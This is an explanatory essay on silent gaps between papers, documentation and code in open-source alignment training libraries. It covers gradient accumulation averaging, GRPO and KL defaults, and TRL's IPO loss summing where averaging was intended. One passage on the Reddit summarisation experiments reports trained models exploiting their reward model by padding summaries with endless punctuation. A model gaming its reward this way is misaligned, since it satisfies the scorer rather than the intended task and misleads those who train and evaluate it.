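# How documentation and code diverge in open-source alignment training libraries

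## What a training library promises and where the promise can fail

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is a much shorter round of training that then turns this raw predictor into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a second model trained on human judgements or a program such as a unit test. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts post-training methods largely by the type of scorer they use.

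A training library is open-source software that runs SFT, preference tuning or RL on a language model. Most alignment researchers install one instead of writing their own. They specify a model and a dataset, change a few options, and report in a paper that they used a certain method with certain settings. Readers then assume that the method, including its formula, matches the original publication, but they have probably never opened the code that determines whether it does.

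Drift is a gap between a library's code and its description in a paper or on a documentation page, whether the gap opened over time or existed at the first release. Much drift is harmless and some is deliberate. The troublesome cases are silent faults, which change the result of training without raising an exception or making the run look abnormal. Lambert tells students in *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training that the hardest bugs are silent faults rather than errors in the mathematics. His examples include runs that finish and produce a model even though the loss counts the prompt's tokens, a reward is attached to the wrong position, or old probabilities are used in place of current ones.

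### The libraries

Published work on open models leans on a small number of libraries.

- TRL comes from Hugging Face, the company that hosts a large share of openly released models, and implements more than 75 post-training methods.
- OpenRLHF spreads RL over many GPUs and has no company behind it.
- verl, which ByteDance maintains, targets very large runs, up to models of 671 billion parameters.
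- LLaMA-Factory starts fine-tuning from a single script and hands its preference tuning to TRL.
- NeMo-RL is NVIDIA's library for RL post-training, the successor to its NeMo-Aligner.
- torchtune is the fine-tuning library of the PyTorch project, with code from Meta.

The relative popularity of these libraries depends on the measure. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a release announcement from March, lists 3 million monthly downloads for TRL, 101,600 for verl and 25,600 for LLaMA-Factory, but LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many GitHub stars as TRL.

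The libraries are also less independent than a list of them suggests. LLaMA-Factory calls TRL directly. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* contains a note that the loss derives from a specific TRL commit, and verl's source code credits TRL for one of its advantage functions. Agreement between two libraries on a formula is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because one may have copied the other.

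With version 1.0, TRL also made part of its promise explicit. Its stable trainers now follow semantic versioning, which requires a new major version number for any change that breaks users' programs. An experimental section of the library has no such guarantee. The guarantee covers names and interfaces but not whether a trainer's loss is correct.

### SFT and the batch that does not fit in memory

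SFT has the simplest loss. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th prompt in a batch, $y_i$ for its example response, $y_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of that response (a word or a piece of one) and $|y_i|$ for the number of tokens in it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$; it gives every possible next token a probability. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}), \qquad N = \sum_i |y_i|$$

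where $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss falls as the model gives the example's tokens higher probability. $N$ counts response tokens only. The code has to leave out the prompt and the padding, the filler that brings sequences to equal length, and it does so with a mask of ones and zeros. It also has to shift everything by one place, because the model's output at position $t$ is a prediction for position $t+1$. Without the shift the model would learn to repeat the token it has just read, and the loss curve would look excellent.

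A batch of, say, 64 long responses often exceeds a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation gets round this. The library cuts the batch into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each, adds the gradients up, and only then lets the optimiser (the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights) take one step. Users expect the result to equal one large batch, and the expectation has a proof behind it: the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If micro-batch $k$ has summed token loss $S_k$ and $n_k$ response tokens, then

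$$\nabla_\theta \, \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k} = \frac{1}{\sum_k n_k} \sum_k \nabla_\theta S_k .$$

How a batch is split does not affect training, apart from rounding and the randomness of dropout. Many papers therefore report the total batch size and leave out how it was split to fit the hardware.

The catch is in the denominator. The library must divide by the token count of the whole batch, which a single micro-batch does not know. The tempting shortcut is to let each micro-batch compute its own mean and then to average the means:

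$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

with $K$ the number of micro-batches. This equals the true mean in general only when all the $n_k$ are the same. Take two micro-batches with 100 and 900 response tokens. Under the true mean each token has a weight of 1/1000. Under the mean of means a token in the first has 1/200 and a token in the second 1/1800, nine times less. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, trace the shortcut to pretraining code, where it did no harm: pretraining packs text into blocks of equal length, so the counts match. SFT responses vary in length, and there the counts almost never do.

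### DPO, from the paper to the weight update

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows best how many layers a formula passes through. It trains on pairs, without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, m\big)\right], \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

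Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred and $y^-$ the rejected response, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin $m$ measures how much further the policy has moved towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. At the first step policy and reference are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, whatever the value of beta. The gradient for one pair is

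$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big),$$

which shrinks towards zero once the margin is wide. With a larger $\beta$ it shrinks sooner, and the policy stays nearer the reference.

The next layer is the documentation page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. It gives the same formula in the same symbols, followed by a table of about fifteen variants that a user can select with the option `loss_type`. The meaning of `beta` changes between variants. For identity preference optimization (IPO), it is what the IPO paper writes as $\tau$, and for the hinge loss it is the reciprocal of a margin.

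The page's opening example passes the trainer only a model name and a dataset, and leaves more than a hundred configuration settings at their defaults. Beta is 0.1, and the trainer cuts sequences off at 1,024 tokens. The learning rate is $10^{-6}$, whereas the general class from which TRL's configuration inherits has $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so anyone who relied on the parent class's documentation would be wrong by a factor of fifty. (The DPO page does list the four defaults that differ.) Each GPU takes eight examples per step and gradient accumulation is off, so the same script trains with batches of 8 on one GPU and 64 on a machine with eight. Other libraries keep their defaults elsewhere. According to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, the launch script there loads an example file for a small mathematics run if the user names no configuration.

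In the code beneath the configuration, torchtune's DPO loss takes only a few lines. It subtracts the rejected log-probability from the preferred one for the policy, does the same for the reference, takes the difference between the two results, multiplies it by beta, and applies the log-sigmoid. A careful reader can check those lines against the paper by eye. But the function receives four log-probabilities that earlier code has already computed. That code handles the mask, the shift, and the truncation, and it either sums or averages a response's token log-probabilities. TRL made the wrong choice between summing and averaging for its IPO loss. Discrepancies are more likely to go unnoticed in this earlier code than in the loss function, which most resembles the paper.

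The last component is external software that the library calls. PyTorch automatically computes the gradient from the loss. DeepSpeed, a Microsoft package, splits the optimiser's memory among GPUs or moves it to the main processor, so the gradient passes through DeepSpeed before reaching the weights. In RL, vLLM generates the responses because it is much faster at this than the training code. It computes probabilities in its own way, so they can differ slightly from the trainer's.

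### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024 and is the RL method that most of these libraries now feature. For a prompt $q$ the policy writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$, its rollouts, and each gets a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a response is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

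Every token of a response shares that one advantage. Training may take several steps on the same rollouts, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote them, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A ratio tracks the movement token by token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The original loss averages over the tokens of each response, which gives the response a score $J_i$, and then takes the mean score of the group with a minus sign:

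$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the ratio after clipping, which holds it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With TRL's default $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token in a good response stops receiving encouragement once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token in a bad response stops receiving discouragement once its probability has fallen by a fifth. $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty, a per-token estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between policy and reference model:

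$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

with both probabilities taken at token $o_{i,t}$. It is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. Beta sets its weight.

The old policy and the reference model are different but easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes clipping as a way to keep updates from straying too far from the reference policy, but the formula directly above that sentence has the old policy in the denominator. By default, TRL doesn't load a reference model for GRPO, because it sets beta to 0.0, which removes the KL penalty. Hugging Face states this openly and cites several studies that found the term inessential. To use GRPO in verl, a user must change the advantage estimator, whose default belongs to an older method. verl's documentation also says to turn on the option that adds the KL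 term to the loss, which is off by default. Someone who makes only the first change gets group advantages but no KL term in the loss, and could still describe the run as GRPO.

Documentation and code can differ even in how they compute the standard deviation. Lambert's lecture defines it with a division by $G$, but the accompanying code calls PyTorch's `std`, which divides by $G-1$ by default. verl also divides by $G-1$. For four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the written formula gives the successful response an advantage of 1.73, while the code gives it 1.5. For groups of eight, the difference is about 6 percent. It probably does little harm because it applies evenly to every response in groups of the same size, but nobody would find it by watching a run.

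The loss value is little help here. On the first step after generation, every ratio is 1 and the advantages in a group cancel, so the reward term of the original loss is zero even though its gradient is not. Only the KL penalty, if it is enabled, contributes to the logged loss. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a respondent explained to a worried user that this was correct behaviour.

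### Six kinds of gap

Somewhere between the printed formula and the changed weights, description and computation can part in at least six ways.

| Gap | A case | Documentation error in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation misdescribes the code | TRL's GRPO page names truncated importance sampling as a default, but the default setting selects masking | Yes |
| The code departs from the paper | verl averages the GRPO loss over all tokens by default, the paper response by response | No, if the page states the departure |
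| The code matches the written formula, but its gradient does not optimise the stated objective | NeMo-RL corrected the gradient of its KL penalty in 2026 | No |
| A default changes between releases | TRL turned on token-level averaging for GRPO in August 2025 | Only if the page lags behind the release |
| The library accepts an option that has no effect | TRL's sequence-level ratio changes nothing when each batch of rollouts serves a single update | Only if the page omits the condition |
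| The fault lies in software beneath the library | A DeepSpeed fault reached TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory | No |

A documentation error in the strict sense is a statement about the code that is false for the version it describes. The first row gives an example involving importance sampling, which reweights rollouts to correct for differences between vLLM's probabilities and the trainer's. Truncation caps extreme weights, while masking discards the samples. According to the prose on Hugging Face's page, the trainer uses truncation, but the list of defaults further down gives the masking option `sequence_mask`. People write the prose, while documentation software generates the list from the code, so the prose can become outdated when the code changes. Copying text between trainers can also introduce errors. The DPO page first states that DPO requires preference pairs, but its parameter list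 gives two other dataset types as the supported ones. A neighbouring entry refers to the SFT trainer's configuration, so the text was very likely copied from there. TRL's developers deliberately encourage duplication between trainers, and comments are copied along with the code.

Strict errors of this sort can waste a user's training run. In *The usage of the variable "epoch" is confusing*, a forum post about TRL's older PPO trainer, a user pointed out that the documentation's loop treated each batch as an epoch, while the example script in the repository treated an epoch as a full pass over the data. Anyone who relied on the wrong definition would train for the wrong length of time.

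A library can depart from a paper and still have accurate documentation. verl's documentation names the original GRPO averaging rule, gives a reason for not using it (possible instability with long responses) and lists the option that restores it. The mismatch arises when a researcher uses verl's default, writes "GRPO" and cites DeepSeekMath without stating the averaging rule.

Changed defaults cause a similar problem. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) uses TRL's commit history to date the library's switch to token-level averaging. Even if the documentation was accurate for the releases before and after the switch, readers of a paper that reports "default settings" without a version number could not tell which loss it used.

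The table's example of an option without effect is documented. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces GRPO's per-token ratios with one ratio per response, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that the setting matters only when the policy has changed since it generated the rollouts. Hugging Face's DPO page also notes that the trainer ignores a request for reduced numerical precision if the user has already loaded the model. Without these notes, both cases would be documentation errors, even though the code would be the same.

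Problems with the KL gradient are the hardest to spot because the paper, documentation and code can all agree. A formula can estimate the divergence correctly on average while its gradient, on average, points in a different direction from the gradient of the divergence. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the verl fork nano-verl, lists separate options for the value of the KL estimate and for an unbiased gradient, which makes sense only if choosing the first does not determine the second. Pan found that a NeMo-RL developer tried the corrected gradient in June 2025 and withdrew it because it brought no gain, and that a fix about a year later made it standard for every run with a KL penalty. In the DeepSpeed fault that Limozin and colleagues identified, part of the gradient was lost after the training library had finished its work, and the library's own loss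 was not at fault.

So there are three separate comparisons to make: documentation against code, paper against code, and intended objective against the gradient that reaches the weights. Answering one correctly does not answer the other two.

Libraries do catch some mistakes immediately. If a configuration names a loss that verl doesn't support, verl stops with an error and lists the valid names. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page, from an earlier torchtune release, shows a similar check. Another torchtune page gives the import path for the hinge loss as `torchtune.modules.loss`, although the source code now has it under `torchtune.rlhf.loss`. Unless an alias supports the old path, the user finds out within seconds. Wrong arithmetic produces no such error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can catch every silent bug, and suggests numerical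 gradient checks for wrong gradients. These checks change a weight slightly, measure how the loss changes, and compare that with the gradient the software reports. The biased KL gradient would pass, because it is the exact derivative of the formula in the code. The DeepSpeed fault would also pass if the check stopped at the library's loss, since the gradient was still intact at that point.

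## The IPO loss in TRL: a sum where an average was needed

TRL's first IPO loss would also have passed a numerical gradient check. Its one line of arithmetic matched the equation in the IPO paper, and PyTorch differentiated that line correctly. But earlier code passed it the sum of each response's token log-probabilities, and IPO was meant to use the average.

### What IPO changes in DPO

IPO is a remedy for overfitting in DPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that beats another in every comparison in the data. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the two grows, so its optimum gives the losing response a probability of zero, regardless of beta or the reference model. This case is common because preference datasets often contain each pair only once, and a single comparison is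 always unanimous.

IPO gives the margin a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the margin $m$ of the DPO loss, the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses. Training widens the margin when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above. A large beta puts the target close to zero, which keeps the policy near the reference model. Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one always preferred, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one half. With beta at 1, their formula gives the preferred response a probability of 62 percent, while DPO gives it 100 percent.

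A language model assigns probabilities token by token, so the log-probability of a whole response is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The averaged version divides this by $|y|$, the number of tokens. With IPO, that division can decide which way the gradient points.

### How the sum got in

TRL added IPO in December 2023 with version 0.7.5, whose release notes are titled *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*. To use it, users ran the DPO trainer with `loss_type` set to `ipo`.

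*Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Training Note* (Clay, 2024) reproduces the loss function as it stood at the start of January 2024. The function handles four losses: `sigmoid` (ordinary DPO), `hinge`, `ipo` and `kto_pair`. It computes $h$ from four log-probabilities, then branches on the loss the user has chosen. The `ipo` branch subtracts `1 / (2 * self.beta)` from $h$ and squares the result, under a comment that refers to equation 17 of the IPO paper.

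The published equation 17 multiplies the square by beta (the paper's $\tau$), and TRL's code doesn't. Anyone who looked up the equation would have found this difference, but it isn't the one that matters. The factor doesn't move the minimum, and the algebra leading to the equation doesn't produce it, so TRL was right to leave it out. AdamW, TRL's default optimiser, also largely cancels a constant factor like this.

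The difference was in the code that prepared the four log-probabilities. DPO needs sums, and the `ipo` branch received the same sums as the `sigmoid` branch, although IPO needs averages. A helper function that Tony363 (2023) posted on GitHub in July 2023 has a switch named `average_log_prob`, which is off by default. TRL's trainer had a helper with the same switch, so it could already compute averages when IPO was added, but nobody had turned the switch on.

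### A worked example

In this example, the preferred response has 200 tokens, and the policy gives each token a log-probability 0.05 nats higher than the reference model does. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.05 nats makes a token about 5 percent more probable.) The policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to the rejected response. Beta is 0.1, so the target is 5.

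| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Margin $h$ | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 0.05 |
| Target | 5 | 5 |
| Loss | 25 | 24.5 |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ | +10 | −9.9 |
| Effect of the next update | Narrows the margin | Widens the margin |

The two versions give nearly the same loss but opposite updates. Both also start with a loss of 25, because $h$ is zero on the first step, so a user watching the log would have had little evidence of the error.

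Summing does less harm in DPO, which has no target margin to overshoot. With the same summed margin of 10 and the same beta, the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.27, so training slows down but continues in the same direction.

Some algebra shows how far apart the two versions of IPO are. If both responses have $L$ tokens and the summed margin is $H$, the averaged loss is

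$$\left(\frac{H}{L} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{L^2}\left(H - \frac{L}{2\beta}\right)^2 .$$

Averaging with a given beta therefore sets the same target as summing with beta divided by $L$. For 200-token responses, averaging with a beta of 0.1 corresponds to summing with a beta of 0.0005. A wide enough search over beta would correct the error if every response had the same length, but lengths vary, and the summed loss sets the same total target for every pair. With a beta of 0.1, a pair of 20-token responses has to reach a margin of 0.25 nats per token, and a pair of 2,000-token responses only 0.0025.

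At this beta, the averaged loss also has a strange target, a margin of 5 nats per token, which is a factor of about 150 in probability. If the reference model already gives a token a probability of one half, training can at most double it, so nearly all of the margin has to come from making the rejected response less likely. Training will rarely reach that margin. A beta that suits the summed loss is wrong for the averaged loss, and vice versa.

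### The comparison that exposed the error

In January 2024 Hugging Face published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and TRL's `kto_pair` adapted it to pairs. The recipe for the experiments, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, specifies two starting models: the SFT version of Zephyr, trained on the UltraFeedback preference data, and OpenHermes 2.5, trained on data from OpenOrca. Hugging Face's collection of the released models, *Comparing DPO with IPO and KTO*, lists OpenHermes 2.5 as a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The recipe covers ten values of beta (0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) for each model and loss, at a fixed learning rate, for a total of 60 runs. Hugging Face evaluated the results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which a stronger model grades the answers out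 of 10.

After consulting the IPO paper's authors, Hugging Face found that TRL's IPO loss should have used an average instead of a sum. It corrected the code in pull request 1265, repeated the experiments and added a correction to its post. In the new results, IPO performed as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data, which the first results had not shown.

Searching over beta had not fixed the summed loss, and the algebra above suggests why. For a 200-token response, the smallest beta in the recipe gives the summed loss a target of 50 nats in total, or 0.25 per token. The largest beta gives the averaged loss a target of 0.56 per token. At that length, then, the two searches don't overlap, and every summed run has a target closer to the reference model than any averaged run does. The first comparison probably tested IPO models that had barely changed during training.

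The corrected ranking rests on one run per setting, since the recipe has no loop over random seeds, and differences of a few hundredths on MT-Bench could easily be noise. Argilla's summary *RLHF and alternatives* (March 2024) reports that IPO did well with Zephyr but that the advantage did not carry over to OpenHermes, and it recommends more experiments. That IPO is level with DPO is about as much as the design can support. The correction still shows that an implementation error was large enough to change the ranking of methods in a careful comparison by the library's own developers.

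Users got a brief account of the fix. According to the notes for TRL 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, the developers fixed issues with the IPO loss, and results are now consistent with the newest experiments. The pull request title listed underneath adds that the trainer uses `average_log_prob` when the loss is IPO. For anyone who upgraded and kept the same configuration file, the meaning of beta changed by a factor of the response length, with no renamed option and no warning. Argilla told its readers to install TRL's development version for IPO because of an unexplained "discrepancy". That advice was probably already out of date, since version 0.7.11 had come out in February.

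### Whether the IPO paper settled the choice

Read literally, the IPO loss in Azar et al. favours the sum, because it contains $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of a complete response, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. TRL's first version faithfully implemented the printed formula.

The paper's experiments could not have revealed the problem. They are bandit problems, in which the policy picks one of three or four actions and receives a preference. Each action has a length of one, so the sum and the average are the same. Azar and colleagues left language models, where responses vary in length, to future work.

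The case fits awkwardly under either "documentation against code" or "paper against code". The code and the paper originally agreed, but neither did what was intended when the method was applied to real text. The fix then made the code differ from the paper. For some time afterwards, TRL's documentation described the averaging as following the paper, which contains no such averaging.

### The case for averaging

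*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, June 2024), which Azar co-wrote, supplied the missing argument. It acknowledges that the IPO paper tested the method only on bandits and did not discuss averaging, and it cites TRL's pull request as an example of an implementation that differs from the article it is based on.

SFT and the preference losses treat length inconsistently. SFT averages over tokens, which puts long and short examples on the same scale. DPO and IPO use the log-probabilities of whole responses, which become more negative with every token. It isn't clear what dividing by the length to correct for this would optimise, because the preference losses are not linear in the log-probability.

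Their answer is an operator $F$ that replaces the probability of a response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities and then rescales so that everything adds up to one:

$$F\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z(x)}$$

The standard theory behind DPO says which policy is best for a given reward $R$ and reference model: take the reference probabilities and multiply them by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Grinsztajn and colleagues apply $F$ to the reference model first, find the best policy in that rescaled space, and then undo $F$. Solving for the reward gives

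$$R(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z'(x),$$

where $Z'$ collects the scaling terms. These depend only on the prompt, so they cancel when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is the ordinary DPO or IPO loss with averages in place of sums.

The derivation makes averaging coherent, but it doesn't make summing a mistake. The sum follows just as strictly if one doesn't apply $F$, and length-independence comes from the choice to apply it. The case for averaging therefore has to rest on empirical results.

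Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and IPO with and without averaging. A reward model ranked the training pairs and scored the finished summaries. The best beta for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages. For DPO, it was 0.1 with sums and 3 with averages. The main text describes this shift as tenfold, but the values in the appendix show that it is thirtyfold. The models' summaries were around 50 tokens long, so the shift is roughly what we would expect from dividing by $L$.

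The averaged versions learned more slowly, reached a higher reward for a while, and ended at about the same level. Under all four methods, the trained model eventually learned to exploit the reward model, for instance by ending a summary with endless punctuation, and averaging made this worse. Excluding the last quarter of training, the averaged versions achieved higher rewards for summaries of a given length. This advantage is modest and was measured on one task with short responses, using a reward model that agreed with the human labels on only 72 percent of the validation pairs.

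Later work has moved towards averaging, but not universally. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) gives an informal derivation that its author admits was worked backwards from the desired result. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that ordinary DPO is the special case of a more general loss in which every response counts as having length one, however many tokens it contains, which is the bandit assumption applied to text. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised losses, including an averaged DPO, for training a series of released models.

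By contrast, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) explicitly defines both DPO and IPO without length normalisation. A year after TRL's fix, the name IPO still referred to two different losses. If a paper reports "IPO, beta 0.1" without naming the library and version, readers have to guess which loss it used.

### How copies spread

Other libraries also copied TRL's loss function, but the January 2024 fix was outside that function and left the `ipo` line unchanged. Any copy of the line, whether made before or after the fix, is therefore correct only if the surrounding code supplies averages. This requirement isn't apparent from the formula or the comment about equation 17.

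The early version of torchtune's DPO loss cites a fixed TRL commit as its source and, like TRL at the time, offered a choice of loss types that included `ipo` and `kto_pair`. By version 0.4, the developers had split the options into separate classes. The torchtune source code for that version refers to an `IPOLoss` and cites another fixed TRL commit for SimPO, a related method that uses average log-probabilities and no reference model. The early torchtune page documents `kto_pair`, which TRL has since dropped from its DPO trainer.

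The chip company Cerebras also has a copy, with the loss types `sigmoid`, `hinge`, `ipo` and `dpop`. It credits TRL with a link to the main branch instead of a particular commit. Hugging Face has since rewritten the DPO trainer, so the link now leads to different code from what Cerebras copied. torchtune's link to a fixed commit makes it easier to check the copy against its source, although it doesn't bring in later corrections.

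### What TRL computes now

TRL has averaged the log-probabilities for `ipo` since version 0.7.11. Hugging Face still lists the option in the 2026 documentation but no longer mentions averaging in the entry.

A newer entry in the same table makes the omission more misleading. The option `sigmoid_norm` is DPO with averages, and its description states that it divides by the number of tokens. Although every statement about IPO in the table is true, someone who reads the two entries together would reasonably conclude that `sigmoid_norm` averages and `ipo` sums, and would then choose beta for the wrong loss.

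## Gradient accumulation: two faults and the papers they affected

TRL's IPO fault affected one loss in one library and lasted about two months. Two faults in gradient accumulation lasted much longer and affected SFT, the first stage of most alignment pipelines. Both change what the model learns when a library splits a batch to fit it into memory. The averaging fault gives some tokens more weight than others. The offloading fault, in DeepSpeed, discards part of the gradient when the optimiser runs on the CPU. Several research groups compared their new methods with SFT models that one or both faults had weakened.

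### An average of averages

Take a batch of two micro-batches. One has 10 response tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and the other has 90 with a mean loss of 1.0. The true mean is

$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{100} = 1.1 .$$

A library that averages within each micro-batch and then averages the two results gets 1.5. Each token in the short micro-batch also counts nine times as much in the gradient as a token in the long one, as in the earlier split into 100 and 900 tokens.

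The logged loss isn't always too high. If $a_k$ is the mean loss of micro-batch $k$, $n_k$ its number of response tokens and $\bar{n}$ the average of those numbers, then

$$\text{faulty mean} - \text{true mean} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(n_k, a_k)}{\bar{n}} .$$

When short micro-batches have the higher loss per token, as in the example, the covariance is negative and the faulty figure is too high. If we swap the two losses, the true mean is 1.9 and the faulty one is still 1.5, which is too low. When length and loss are unrelated, the logged loss is correct but the tokens in short micro-batches still have too much weight in the gradient, so a user can't rule out the fault by looking at the loss.

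The same thing happens between GPUs. Each GPU computes the mean loss of its own examples, and the training software then averages the gradients across the GPUs. Turning off gradient accumulation therefore doesn't help anyone who trains on more than one GPU.

### The reports of October 2024

A researcher called Zhaofeng described this fault in 2021, years before most users heard of it, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. About a week later, Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the Unsloth library for fine-tuning on modest hardware, traced the cause in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024).

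The experiment used a total batch of 16 examples, split in five ways, from all 16 at once to one at a time. The training loss was higher with more accumulation steps. Removing the denominator from the loss, and so training on the plain sum of the token losses, made all the loss curves coincide. This is evidence against the popular theory that the gap came from rounding errors that build up as the software adds gradients, because the version without the denominator has just as many additions to round.

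They also checked whether the fault changed the trained weights, using LoRA adapters (small matrices that some users train in place of the full model). The distance from the full-batch weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps rose, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. They write that their fix reduces the error more than tenfold, but the rounding error seems to limit the reduction to about fourfold. Their proof that naive accumulation always gives a higher loss applies only to a case in which the covariance is negative, because it assumes that every sequence has the same total loss and so that shorter sequences have a higher loss per token.

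On 17 October, Hugging Face merged a fix into Transformers, the library whose general trainer TRL extends. With the fix, the trainer fetches all the micro-batches for one update before it processes the first (muellerzr, 2024). It counts their labelled tokens and passes the total to the loss function as `num_items_in_batch`, so that the function can divide each micro-batch's summed loss by the count for the whole batch. The fix also closed a complaint in TRL's issue tracker that gradient accumulation gave worse results than the equivalent batch size.

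During the review, muellerzr reported that full fine-tuning with padding did not seem to be affected. This result probably differs from the Unsloth report because the tests used different micro-batch sizes. muellerzr compared four micro-batches of 8 examples with one batch of 32. The total length of eight examples varies less, relative to its average, than the length of a single example, so the weights are closer to equal. Daniel and Michael Han found the largest distortion with one example per micro-batch, which is how people tend to train when their hardware has little memory.

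The repair took several attempts. In a forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported that the loss grew with the number of accumulation steps, then found that this no longer happened in the development version. Unsloth later patched a bug that scaled the loss twice for models such as Gemma 3 under Transformers 4.57. In May 2026, Transformers' *Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the token count. The trainer had been counting the first token of a sequence whenever it had a label, even though the model makes no prediction for that token because nothing comes before it. In SFT, the first token normally belongs to the prompt and has no label, so the error mostly affected training on whole texts.

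Hugging Face's current documentation page, *Gradient accumulation*, has a diagram in which four accumulated micro-batches produce the same update as one batch four times the size. Further down, the page adds that for this to hold with a custom loss function, the function has to accept `num_items_in_batch` and divide by it. Otherwise the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps, and if the function returns a mean, as most do, the result is again an average of averages.

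### Is equal weight per example a mistake?

A commenter in *Bugs in LLM Training*, an NHacker Next discussion of the Unsloth report, called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug" because it weights every example equally, whereas the fix weights every token equally.

The aim is reasonable, since a dataset may mix one-line answers with long proofs, and a developer may not want the proofs to dominate training. The original GRPO loss weights rollouts in a similar way. Another commenter, oergiR, replied that only the token mean maximises the probability of the data, and that the faulty version raises some probabilities to a power greater than one and others to a power less than one. In the example above, the powers are 5 in the short micro-batch and 5/9 in the long one, the same factors by which the token weights are wrong. This describes the objective correctly, but it is a reason to use the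 token mean only if the developer wants maximum likelihood, which SFT does not require.

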